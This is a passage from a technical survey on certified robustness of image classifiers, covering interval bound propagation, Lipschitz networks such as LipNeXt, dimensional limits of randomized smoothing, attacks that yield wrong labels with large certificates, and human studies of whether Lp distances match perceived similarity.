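Interval bound propagation, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) credits to Gowal and colleagues in 2019, is the simplest form. It starts from the lowest and highest value of every pixel in an L-infinity ball and works out a lowest and highest possible value for each neuron, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres $c$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer has weights $W$ and offsets $b$, its outputs have

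$$\text{centre}=Wc+b,\qquad \text{half-width}=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed. A ReLU, a common nonlinear step between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval, so −0.2 to 1.4 becomes 0 to 1.4.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$, and each can change by up to a budget of 0.1. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Each layer has two neurons, one that adds its two inputs and one that subtracts the second from the first, each followed by a ReLU. After the first layer, the sum lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and the difference between 0.1 and 0.5. These limits are exact, and the ReLU changes nothing because both intervals are positive.

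In the second layer, the adding neuron receives the sum and the difference. Interval arithmetic gives it a range of 0.8 to 1.6. Its true value is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, which lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The interval is twice as wide as it should be because it combines the largest sum, which requires $x_2=0.4$, with the largest difference, which requires $x_2=0.2$. The error grows as the same layer repeats:

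| Layer | Interval for the adding neuron | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 2.0 to 2.8 |

Loose intervals can make a proof fail for a robust network. Suppose the network ends after the second layer and its two outputs are the scores of classes A and B. The true lead of A over B is $2(x_1-x_2)$, which never falls below 0.2, so the prediction is the same everywhere in the ball. Subtracting the two intervals puts the lead between −0.2 and 1.4, which does not rule out B winning. In practice, programs merge this last subtraction with the layer before it, which would make the proof succeed here. They cannot merge earlier layers in the same way because of the ReLUs between them.

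Tighter methods keep track of how neurons depend on each other. Complete verifiers, the most thorough of these, split the problem into cases by whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, and compute bounds for each case. Given enough time, they determine whether each image's prediction can be certified, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

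Adversarial training does not make a network easy to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with an L-infinity budget of 1/255. The network had 25.34% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a complete verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first 500 test images.

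Certified training therefore puts the bounds into the training loss. For each wrong class, interval propagation gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over it anywhere in the ball, and the network learns to make these bounds large. Although intervals are loose, they train better networks than tighter bounds do. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations: tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise, and interval training produces weights for which the intervals are fairly accurate.

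Training on intervals alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, because the intervals exaggerate the danger. Attacks understate it. Newer methods mix the two, for instance by training on

$$z_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,z_{\text{interval}},$$

where $z_{\text{attack}}$ is the lead that remains after an attack and $z_{\text{interval}}$ is the interval's lower limit on the lead. De Palma set $\alpha$ to 0.005 on the shrunken ImageNet images, so the interval has a very small weight. He also trained the network to imitate the internal features of the adversarially trained network, which served as its teacher.

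| Network (64 by 64 ImageNet, budget 1/255) | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% of the first 500 images |
| Certified training alone | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |
| Certified training with the teacher | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

The network trained with the teacher certified 5.6% of the same 500 images, which seem to be harder than average. Its certification gap over the full test set is only 4.2 points, partly because its robust accuracy is seven points below the teacher's. Verification took about 12 days. De Palma tuned the training settings on the test images, as is common in this area, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

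On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64 images, Melis and colleagues reached 28.19% certified accuracy at 1/255, with 40.06% clean accuracy. The budget in all these results is a quarter of the standard ImageNet budget, and the images have about a twelfth as many values as full-size photographs. Certification is harder at larger budgets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues reached 35.84% certified accuracy, while a Lipschitz network called SortNet had reached 40.39%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at such budgets.

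### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate needs only an upper limit on how fast a network's scores can change. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, such a limit follows from the limits for the separate layers. If one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. For a network $F$ made of layers $f_1,\dots,f_K$,

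$$\mathrm{Lip}(F)\le\mathrm{Lip}(f_1)\times\cdots\times\mathrm{Lip}(f_K).$$

In the L2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it multiplies the length of any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about a million.

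Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so each layer has a constant of exactly 1. If the nonlinear steps between these layers never increase distances, the product is 1 however deep the network is, and the network is called 1-Lipschitz.

If the input of a 1-Lipschitz network moves by some L2 distance, its list of scores moves by at most the same distance. Suppose it gives "fire engine" a score of 0.9 and "school bus" 0.4, with every other class lower. The shortest way to make the top two scores equal is to lower the first and raise the second by 0.25 each, which moves the list by

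$$\sqrt{0.25^2+0.25^2}=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt2}\approx0.354.$$

Therefore, no change to the photograph with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.354 can alter the label. For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, the certified radius is the margin between the top two scores divided by $L\sqrt2$; here $L = 1$. This photograph counts towards certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), which requires a margin of 0.2, but not at radius 1, which requires a margin of 1.41.

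A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In one comparison by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a margin of 10.2 on an image, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius on the same image is about 0.24.

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have small margins, so training has to enlarge them. The usual loss penalises the network until the correct class leads by at least $\sqrt2$ times the target radius. This leaves the network less freedom to separate similar classes, and clean accuracy falls as the target radius grows.

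### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks stayed small for years because keeping their weights orthogonal took a lot of computation. BRONet (2025) derives each orthogonal layer from unconstrained weights and applies it to the frequencies of the image, which requires compute-intensive high-precision arithmetic. LiResNet (2023) estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block of layers and adds a penalty to the loss when the product of these constants grows. It sometimes failed with numeric overflow at the low precision that makes large networks practical.

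In January 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, published a design that scales to between one and two billion weights. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a weight matrix, which would make it no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by a small rotation:

$$X\leftarrow X\exp(A),\qquad \exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\cdots$$

Here $A_{ij} = -A_{ji}$ for every row $i$ and column $j$, which guarantees that $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal. When $A$ is two-by-two, it has one free number, and $\exp(A)$ is a rotation by that angle. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, and this step stays on it.

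Computing the full exponential would be too slow, but the steps in training large networks are small, so the first few terms are enough. For a rotation of 0.01 radians, stopping after $A^2$ leaves an error of less than two parts in ten million. These errors add up, so after each pass through the training data the software replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The other change concerns how information moves between neighbouring parts of an image. Most image networks use convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours through a small grid of weights. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (one feature map) preserves all distances only if its grid contains a single non-zero value, 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the map and, if the value is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. It shifts a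 quarter of the channels by one position, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% without shifts and 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

LipNeXt's nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The model leaves out attention, the central operation in transformers such as AdvXL's. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its rate of change has no upper limit. Researchers have designed Lipschitz replacements for it, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

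Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii and compared them with earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. In the table, clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Network | Weights | Certified at L2 radius 36/255 | Certified at L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 35.0% (45.6%) | 14.2% (18.8%) |
| LiResNet++, with generated images | 83 million | 38.3% (49.0%) | not reported |
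| BRONet | 86 million | 37.6% (49.3%) | not reported |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 40.7% (52.3%) | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.3% (55.9%) | 21.1% (40.2%) |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.2% (57.0%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 8.2 points more than LiResNet and has more than twice its clean accuracy, though LiResNet is about forty times smaller. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a point, and BRONet has less than a twentieth of the weights. BRONet was trained with extra images from a generator, while LipNeXt used none on ImageNet, so LipNeXt's architecture may be better than this comparison suggests.

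### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

Any photograph that a smoothed classifier certifies at radius 0.5 is also certified at 36/255. The smoothing results at 0.5 are therefore lower limits for the smaller radius, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Classifier | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 | Network passes per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 41.2% | 22.4% | 1 |
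| Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | at least 49% | 37% | about 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues' denoised smoothing (2022) | at least 71.1% | 54.3% | about 10,000 |

LipNeXt is well behind even the 2019 smoothing results, which came from a much smaller network. The gap to Carlini and colleagues is larger, partly because they could start from a very accurate public classifier. Zhang and colleagues point out that Lipschitz networks can't use standard pretrained classifiers, because a Lipschitz network has to follow special construction rules.

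LipNeXt can certify a prediction with almost no extra computation, because the certificate comes from the margin between the scores it already computes to classify a photograph. Researchers can therefore certify an entire test set, whereas they usually certify smoothed classifiers on 1,000 images or fewer. A service that has to answer immediately could also use such a certificate.

Hu and colleagues also argue that smoothing's error rate, typically below 0.1% per image, is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more votes. The first point depends on the application. The second is weaker than it sounds, because when the votes are unanimous, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of votes needed for the same radius. The number of votes smoothing needs is a serious problem even at the higher error rate.

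Deterministic certificates can also be wrong because their theorems assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of the software for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method, uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than the certificates allowed. Also, a common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping the estimate early makes the certified radius too large.

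Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in low precision, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If each of 32 layers lengthened vectors by 0.1% more than assumed, the errors would compound and make every certified radius about 3% too large. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows how to account for rounding in both the network and the program that checks the margin. His method takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. Engineers can therefore fix the rounding problem, but a deterministic certificate still depends on the correctness of the code that produces it.

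### Scaling Lipschitz networks further

To test whether larger networks would keep improving, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with a target radius of 1. They fixed the depth at 32 layers and varied the width. Each step in the table roughly doubles the number of weights.

| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified at L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
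| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Every doubling of width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but was only 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion weights, those with 32 layers did best.

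Larger networks bring steady gains, but these are small compared with the gap to randomized smoothing. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion weights added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 36/255. At 1.3 points per doubling, reaching the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues achieved with smoothing would take about 25 more doublings, or tens of millions of times as many weights, so larger networks alone will not close the gap.

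More data would probably help. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt's weights without extra data raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Doubling the network's size again and adding generated images raised certified accuracy to 55.8%. Generated images also added 3.1 points for BRONet on ImageNet. However, Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, so each further gain needs twice as much data as the last. Hu and colleagues have not yet trained LipNeXt on large collections of captioned images, which is how AdvXL made its largest gains.

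Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for LipNeXt, so it is unclear whether scaling will shrink the certification gap. An uncertified photograph may have an adversarial example nearby, or the certification method may be too conservative to rule one out. If accuracy under attack and certified accuracy rise at the same rate as networks grow, the gap will stay the same.

Much better Lipschitz networks may be possible, because smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method, as Salman and colleagues proved. Carlini and colleagues' results therefore show that a function with a limited rate of change can classify more than half of ImageNet's photographs correctly and stably at radius 1. Theorists have also proved that certain 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the question remains open for functions with many outputs, which classifiers need.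 Nobody has yet found a way to train a network that matches smoothing's accuracy in a single pass.

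## How much change does a certified radius cover?

At an L2 radius of 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet photographs and Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier certifies 54.3%. But a radius of 1 allows a small change to a photograph. An attacker who spreads it evenly over the 150,528 colour values can move each by only 0.66 of a brightness step, and an ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than one step.

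### From L2 radii to brightness steps

Moving each of $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ makes a change of L2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. No change with the same L-infinity size is longer, since moving any value less only shortens it. So for every change $\delta$,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius $r$ therefore has radius $r/\sqrt d$. For a 224 by 224 photograph, $\sqrt d$ is 388. The table converts some common L2 radii to L-infinity radii and shows two other ways an attacker could use the same L2 distance.

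| L2 radius | Largest L-infinity ball inside | Values that can each change by one step | Most that a single black pixel can brighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.09/255 | about 1,300 | 20 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | about 16,000 | 73 steps |
| 1 | 0.66/255 | about 65,000 | 147 steps |
| 2 | 1.31/255 | all 150,528 | to white |
| 3 | 1.97/255 | all 150,528 | to white |
| 6.1 | 4/255 | all 150,528 | to white |

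At an L2 radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt reaches 41.2% certified accuracy, an attacker can change less than 1% of an image's values by one step (1/255) each. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 length of 1.73, so a certificate of radius 1 doesn't cover that change.

A certificate needs a radius of about 6.1 to cover the standard ImageNet L-infinity budget of 4/255. None of the smoothing results on ImageNet described so far comes close. A specially trained network certifies 39.8% of images at radius 1.5, which covers a budget of just under 1/255. The best figure at radius 3, which covers just under 2/255, is 23.4%. With 100,000 votes the radius cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$, so reaching 6.1 would take noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues' classifier had already fallen to 44% clean accuracy at $\sigma=1$.

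Carlini and colleagues' 54.3% and AdvXL's 71.0% come from different classifiers and refer to different sets of changes, so the difference between them is not a certification gap.

### Why other noise does not help much

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 examined this for L-infinity, and all three found that the radius shrinks as images get larger.

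*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the easiest argument to follow. Suppose a classifier adds up all the colour values and answers A if the total is below a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each value partly cancels in the total, so the total's standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt d$, or $388\sigma$. An attacker who raises every value by $\varepsilon$ raises the total by $\varepsilon d$, or $150{,}528\,\varepsilon$. A shift of $\sigma/388$ per value therefore moves the total by one standard deviation of the noise. The smoothing certificate has to hold for every classifier with the same vote shares, including this one.

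For noise that is independent and identically distributed across values, symmetric and continuous, they proved that the largest certifiable L-infinity radius satisfies

$$r_\infty\le\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are again the vote shares of the top two classes. Take $\sigma=0.5$ and a vote of 99% to 1%. Normal noise certifies 0.76/255, and the bound allows at most 2.3/255 for any other noise of this type, about three times as much.

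Drawing the noise uniformly from a cube, the shape of the L-infinity ball, works poorly. Shifting a cube slightly along all 150,528 axes leaves almost no overlap with its old position, so the certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. At $\sigma=1$ it is below 0.006/255, even if the votes are unanimous. In Kumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the votes depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

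Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution, including noise that is dependent across pixels. Noise that protects every possible classifier has to look much the same after the attacker's shift, or some classifier could vote differently on the shifted noise. The L-infinity ball contains at least $d/2$ very long shifts, towards its corners, that are at right angles to one another, so the noise has to be wide in all those directions at once. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise variance must grow in proportion to $d$ for at least 99% of the pixel values, and that dividing an L2 radius by $\sqrt d$ is almost the best that smoothing can do.

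Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, went further and let the noise vary from picture to picture. They considered two classes and asked two things of a smoothing scheme:

- If class A's share at a picture is at least $\tfrac12+s$, its share stays at least one half everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$.
- For any two pictures at distance 1 or more, some classifier exists whose vote shares on them differ by at least $\ell$.

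When $s$ is small compared with $\ell$, the distance $\varepsilon$ can be at most a constant times $d^{-1/2}$ for L-infinity. For L1 and L2, the limit is a constant that doesn't depend on $d$. Gaussian noise reaches these limits up to a constant factor.

The L1 limit fits their experiments. Their best ImageNet classifiers certify 48% of photographs at an L1 radius of 2 and 39% at a radius of 4. The radii they could certify on CIFAR-10 were of the same order, although its pictures are much smaller. An L1 radius of 4 is enough to turn one black pixel white, but spread evenly over a whole photograph, it changes each value by only 0.007 of a brightness step.

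*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports a theorem by Wu and colleagues that is compatible with the L2 result, though it seems to contradict it. In the theorem, the L2 radius is at most $5/\sqrt d$ times the radius of a ball that holds roughly the top class's share of the noise. The length of the noise grows with $\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ stays fixed, so for normal noise the two factors cancel and the limit is about $5\sigma$ at any resolution.

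### How firm the limit is

The theorems establish how the radius scales, but their constants are too loose to rule out certifying a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet. For a lead of 50 points between the top two classes, Blum and colleagues' bound requires noise with a standard deviation of at least about 0.3 per value, which Cohen and colleagues' networks could handle. Normal noise would need a standard deviation of about 9 for the same guarantee, and the smallest that would work with any kind of noise could lie anywhere between the two. Blum and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

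Yang, Duan and colleagues require distant pictures to stay distinguishable, which is more demanding for L-infinity than their description of it as very mild suggests. Two photographs that differ from black to white in a single colour value are already at distance 1, and no useful classifier has to tell them apart. If classifiers can ignore single values, larger pictures might tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues had argued. The L-infinity radius would stay constant if the noise grew with $\sqrt d$ and the vote shares didn't change.

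Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels, and the larger versions did get larger certificates. But going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at the same $\sigma$ hardly raised the L2 radius, so the L-infinity radius fell by nearly the full factor of seven that the formula predicts. Their explanation is that people build high-resolution datasets for tasks that need the resolution, so the extra pixels aren't redundant.

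All three papers assume that the certificate depends only on how often the network gives each label under noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes the standard smoothing certificate this way. One way around the limit is to use more information about the network. Yang, Duan and colleagues mention a 2019 algorithm that uses many other statistics of the network's output as well, but it is about 100 times slower. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the local Lipschitz constant to get tighter certificates, but its aim is to narrow the certification gap, not to remove the dependence on dimension. Using the structure of problems with many classes might also help in principle, but current methods compare only the top two classes, so the limit applies to them.

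These theorems don't apply to methods that don't rely on smoothing, but the geometry still limits them. Zhang and colleagues tried an L-infinity version of their detector on a CIFAR-10 network. At 2/255, it rejected every attack in the test but also 90.5% of the unaltered pictures. They attribute this to the norm inequality above, saying that a network's Lipschitz constant is much larger for L-infinity than for L2, so the rejection threshold has to be very cautious. Bound propagation avoids the conversion by working with L-infinity balls directly, but De Palma's results with it stop at 1/255 on downscaled photographs.

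### What a certificate leaves open

Suppose a smoothed classifier labels a photograph "fire engine" with a certified radius of 1.16. The certificate applies only to that photograph, and any other photograph needs its own vote over noisy copies. Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it is a good guide to new photographs only if they resemble the test set.

A system in use may also receive pictures that have already been altered, and it has no access to the originals. If an attacker changes the fire engine photograph by an L2 length of 0.5, the label stays the same, but the radius around the altered picture may be as low as 0.66, because moving by some distance can reduce the radius by at most that distance. If an operator refuses every picture with a radius below 0.5, for example, no attack shorter than 0.5 can get a changed label accepted. Zhang and colleagues' detector works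 on the same principle, since a successful attack of limited length can't get far past the boundary between two classes. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attackers who exceed the declared length.

A certified prediction can still be wrong, and an operator who doesn't know the true label can't tell from the prediction's stability whether it is correct.

With smoothing, the certified radius can also be too large, usually with a probability of at most 0.1%. This probability applies each time noise is drawn, so an attacker who can resubmit the same picture gets more chances at an error.

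### Wrong labels with large certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can aim for a stable wrong answer. Their Shadow Attack puts no limit on the length of the change $\delta$. For a wrong label $\bar y$, it looks for the $\delta$ that maximises

$$-L(x+\delta,\bar y)-\lambda_c\,C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)-\lambda_s\,D(\delta).$$

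Here $L$ is the loss for the wrong label, averaged over many noisy copies of the picture. The other terms are penalties meant to keep the change inconspicuous. $C$ measures the average change in each colour, $TV$ measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $D$ measures the differences between the red, green and blue changes. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each penalty counts.

These penalties favour smooth, nearly grey shading, which can have a very large L2 norm. Shading of ten brightness steps across a whole photograph has a norm of about 15. Averaging the loss over noisy copies matters just as much, because it pushes all the copies into the wrong class, and the resulting lopsided vote produces a large radius.

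Ghiasi and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifiers with 300 optimisation steps and 400 noisy copies. One of their examples is a black swan that the classifier labels "hook". The table gives the average certified radius for unaltered and altered photographs.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Unaltered photographs | Altered photographs, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
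| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

They write that their altered images get larger radii on average than natural ones. That is true at all four noise levels they tried on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet only at $\sigma=0.25$, and barely. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, so trying all of them could only raise the figures in the last column. An average radius of 0.64 around a wrong label is already enough to mislead anyone who treats a certificate as a sign that the label is right.

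The attack is consistent with the smoothing theorem, and Ghiasi and colleagues say that the certificate remains "technically correct". Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so if a photograph has a radius of 1.04 and its altered version has a different label and a radius of 0.64, the two images must be at least 1.68 apart. The altered image is therefore outside the photograph's certified ball. The attack shows that a label can't be trusted just because its certified radius is large.

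Interval-trained networks have the same weakness. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, nine small networks correctly labelled and certified an average of 27.9% of the unaltered images. After the attack, they gave 33.1% of the images both a wrong label and a certificate.

Publishing the radius can help an attacker. If the certified radius is 0.5, for example, the attacker can skip any smaller change. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to search for the smallest change that alters the label. The attack found the smallest such change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

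How much the Shadow Attack matters in practice depends on whether people would notice its shading. Ghiasi and colleagues claim the shading is subtle, but they support this with example pictures rather than a test on human observers, so it is unknown what share of their altered photographs people would mistake for the originals.

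## Does an Lp ball contain the images people would call the same?

Raising every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 0.1 makes it a little brighter without changing its content. The change has an L2 norm of 0.1 × 388, or about 39, which is 13 times the limit set by a certificate of radius 3. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This change has an L2 norm of 388 and an L-infinity norm of 1, both the largest possible, yet the two pictures look the same to almost anyone.

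An Lp ball leaves out many changes that people would consider harmless, and it may include changes that they would consider important. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike to a person.

Attackers can exploit harmless changes that fall outside the ball. Sharif and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 images from earlier work, a dog and a horse, that a network labelled "cat" and "truck" after a slight rotation and shift. Each altered image was at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original, out of a possible 55.43, and an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87.

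Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, built an attack in which a person, rather than a norm, judges how similar an altered image is to the original. Their program generates a few altered copies of an image, the person picks the ones that look most like the original, and the program generates new copies based on those. About ten questions to the person were enough to find a copy that the network misclassified. The method also worked against networks trained to resist L-infinity changes.

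### Human tests of Lp distance

To test whether a small Lp distance is enough for people to call two images the same, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small pictures using ten possible labels. They ran a separate study for each of three norms, including L0, which counts the pixels that differ. In each study, one group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures that an attack had altered to fool a robust network but not people, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well.

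For the L0 study, a team member made this last set by hand in a photo editor. For the other two studies, the team steered the attack towards pictures that scored low on structural similarity (SSIM), a formula that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. The table gives the share of participants' labels that matched the original label.

| Norm | Pictures and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
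|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 75 MNIST digits, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the 3% means people saw a different digit. They were nearly as confident as people who saw the unaltered digits.

The budgets were large, however. An L-infinity change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the largest L2 distance possible within that usual budget. In the L-infinity study, even the attack aimed only at the network lowered people's accuracy from 91% to 79%, so 0.1 is probably too much for images this small. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might not mislead people.

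Labels are also a coarse measure of similarity, because a person can see that a photograph has changed and still give it the same label. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how strong a change must be before people notice it, using three 299 by 299 pixel ImageNet photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. For each of ten kinds of change to each photograph, participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when they could just see it. Sen and colleagues kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

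Some of the changes tested every Lp norm at once. If a change moves $s$ values by $a$ brightness steps each and leaves the rest alone, its norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two changes that move the same number of values by the same number of steps have equal Lp norms for every $p$, but participants noticed some of these changes at fewer steps than others, which they would not have done if they judged similarity by an Lp norm. On the cat, they noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values at a median of 62 steps, but a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37 steps. On the panda, they noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 steps, but a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values, at 31 steps.

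L2 distance was also a poor guide to what people noticed when the whole picture changed. On the macaw, participants noticed the pattern from a PGD attack at a median L2 distance of about 4.1, but a shift of every value towards mid-grey only at about 17.3. At 4.1, the typical change per value is only about two brightness steps, so people can probably see some changes that fit inside the standard budget of 4/255. The participants were looking for changes, though, and could go back to the original to compare.

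The L3 norm came closest to people's judgments, but it still varied a great deal between kinds of change. SSIM and another standard image distance did worse, as did distances between a network's internal features. Three photographs are a small sample, but one clear exception is enough to refute the claim being tested, that a single norm works for every image. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks. Of the 27 that used pixel norms, about half did so because other papers had.

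### Classifiers that ignore real changes

A classifier that gives every image the same label is useless, even though no attack can change its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this extreme case to introduce a fault they call excessive invariance. It allows invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered enough that people would give them a new label, while the classifier keeps the old one. Ordinary adversarial examples instead change the classifier's label through an alteration that people would ignore.

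The same classifier can miss changes that alter a point's true class and react to changes that don't. Jacobsen and colleagues used an artificial task in which the two classes are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It gets nearly all test points right. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten coordinates, and the classifier's answer stays the same. An attacker can also shrink the other 490 coordinates of a point on the outer sphere and enlarge the ten to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier assigns it to the inner one.

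A defence can create this fault on handwritten digits. Rounding every MNIST pixel to black (0) or white (1) before classification defeats almost any change smaller than 0.5 per pixel. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can add grey strokes to a 1 so that a person sees a faint 4. Rounding erases those strokes, so the classifier still outputs 1.

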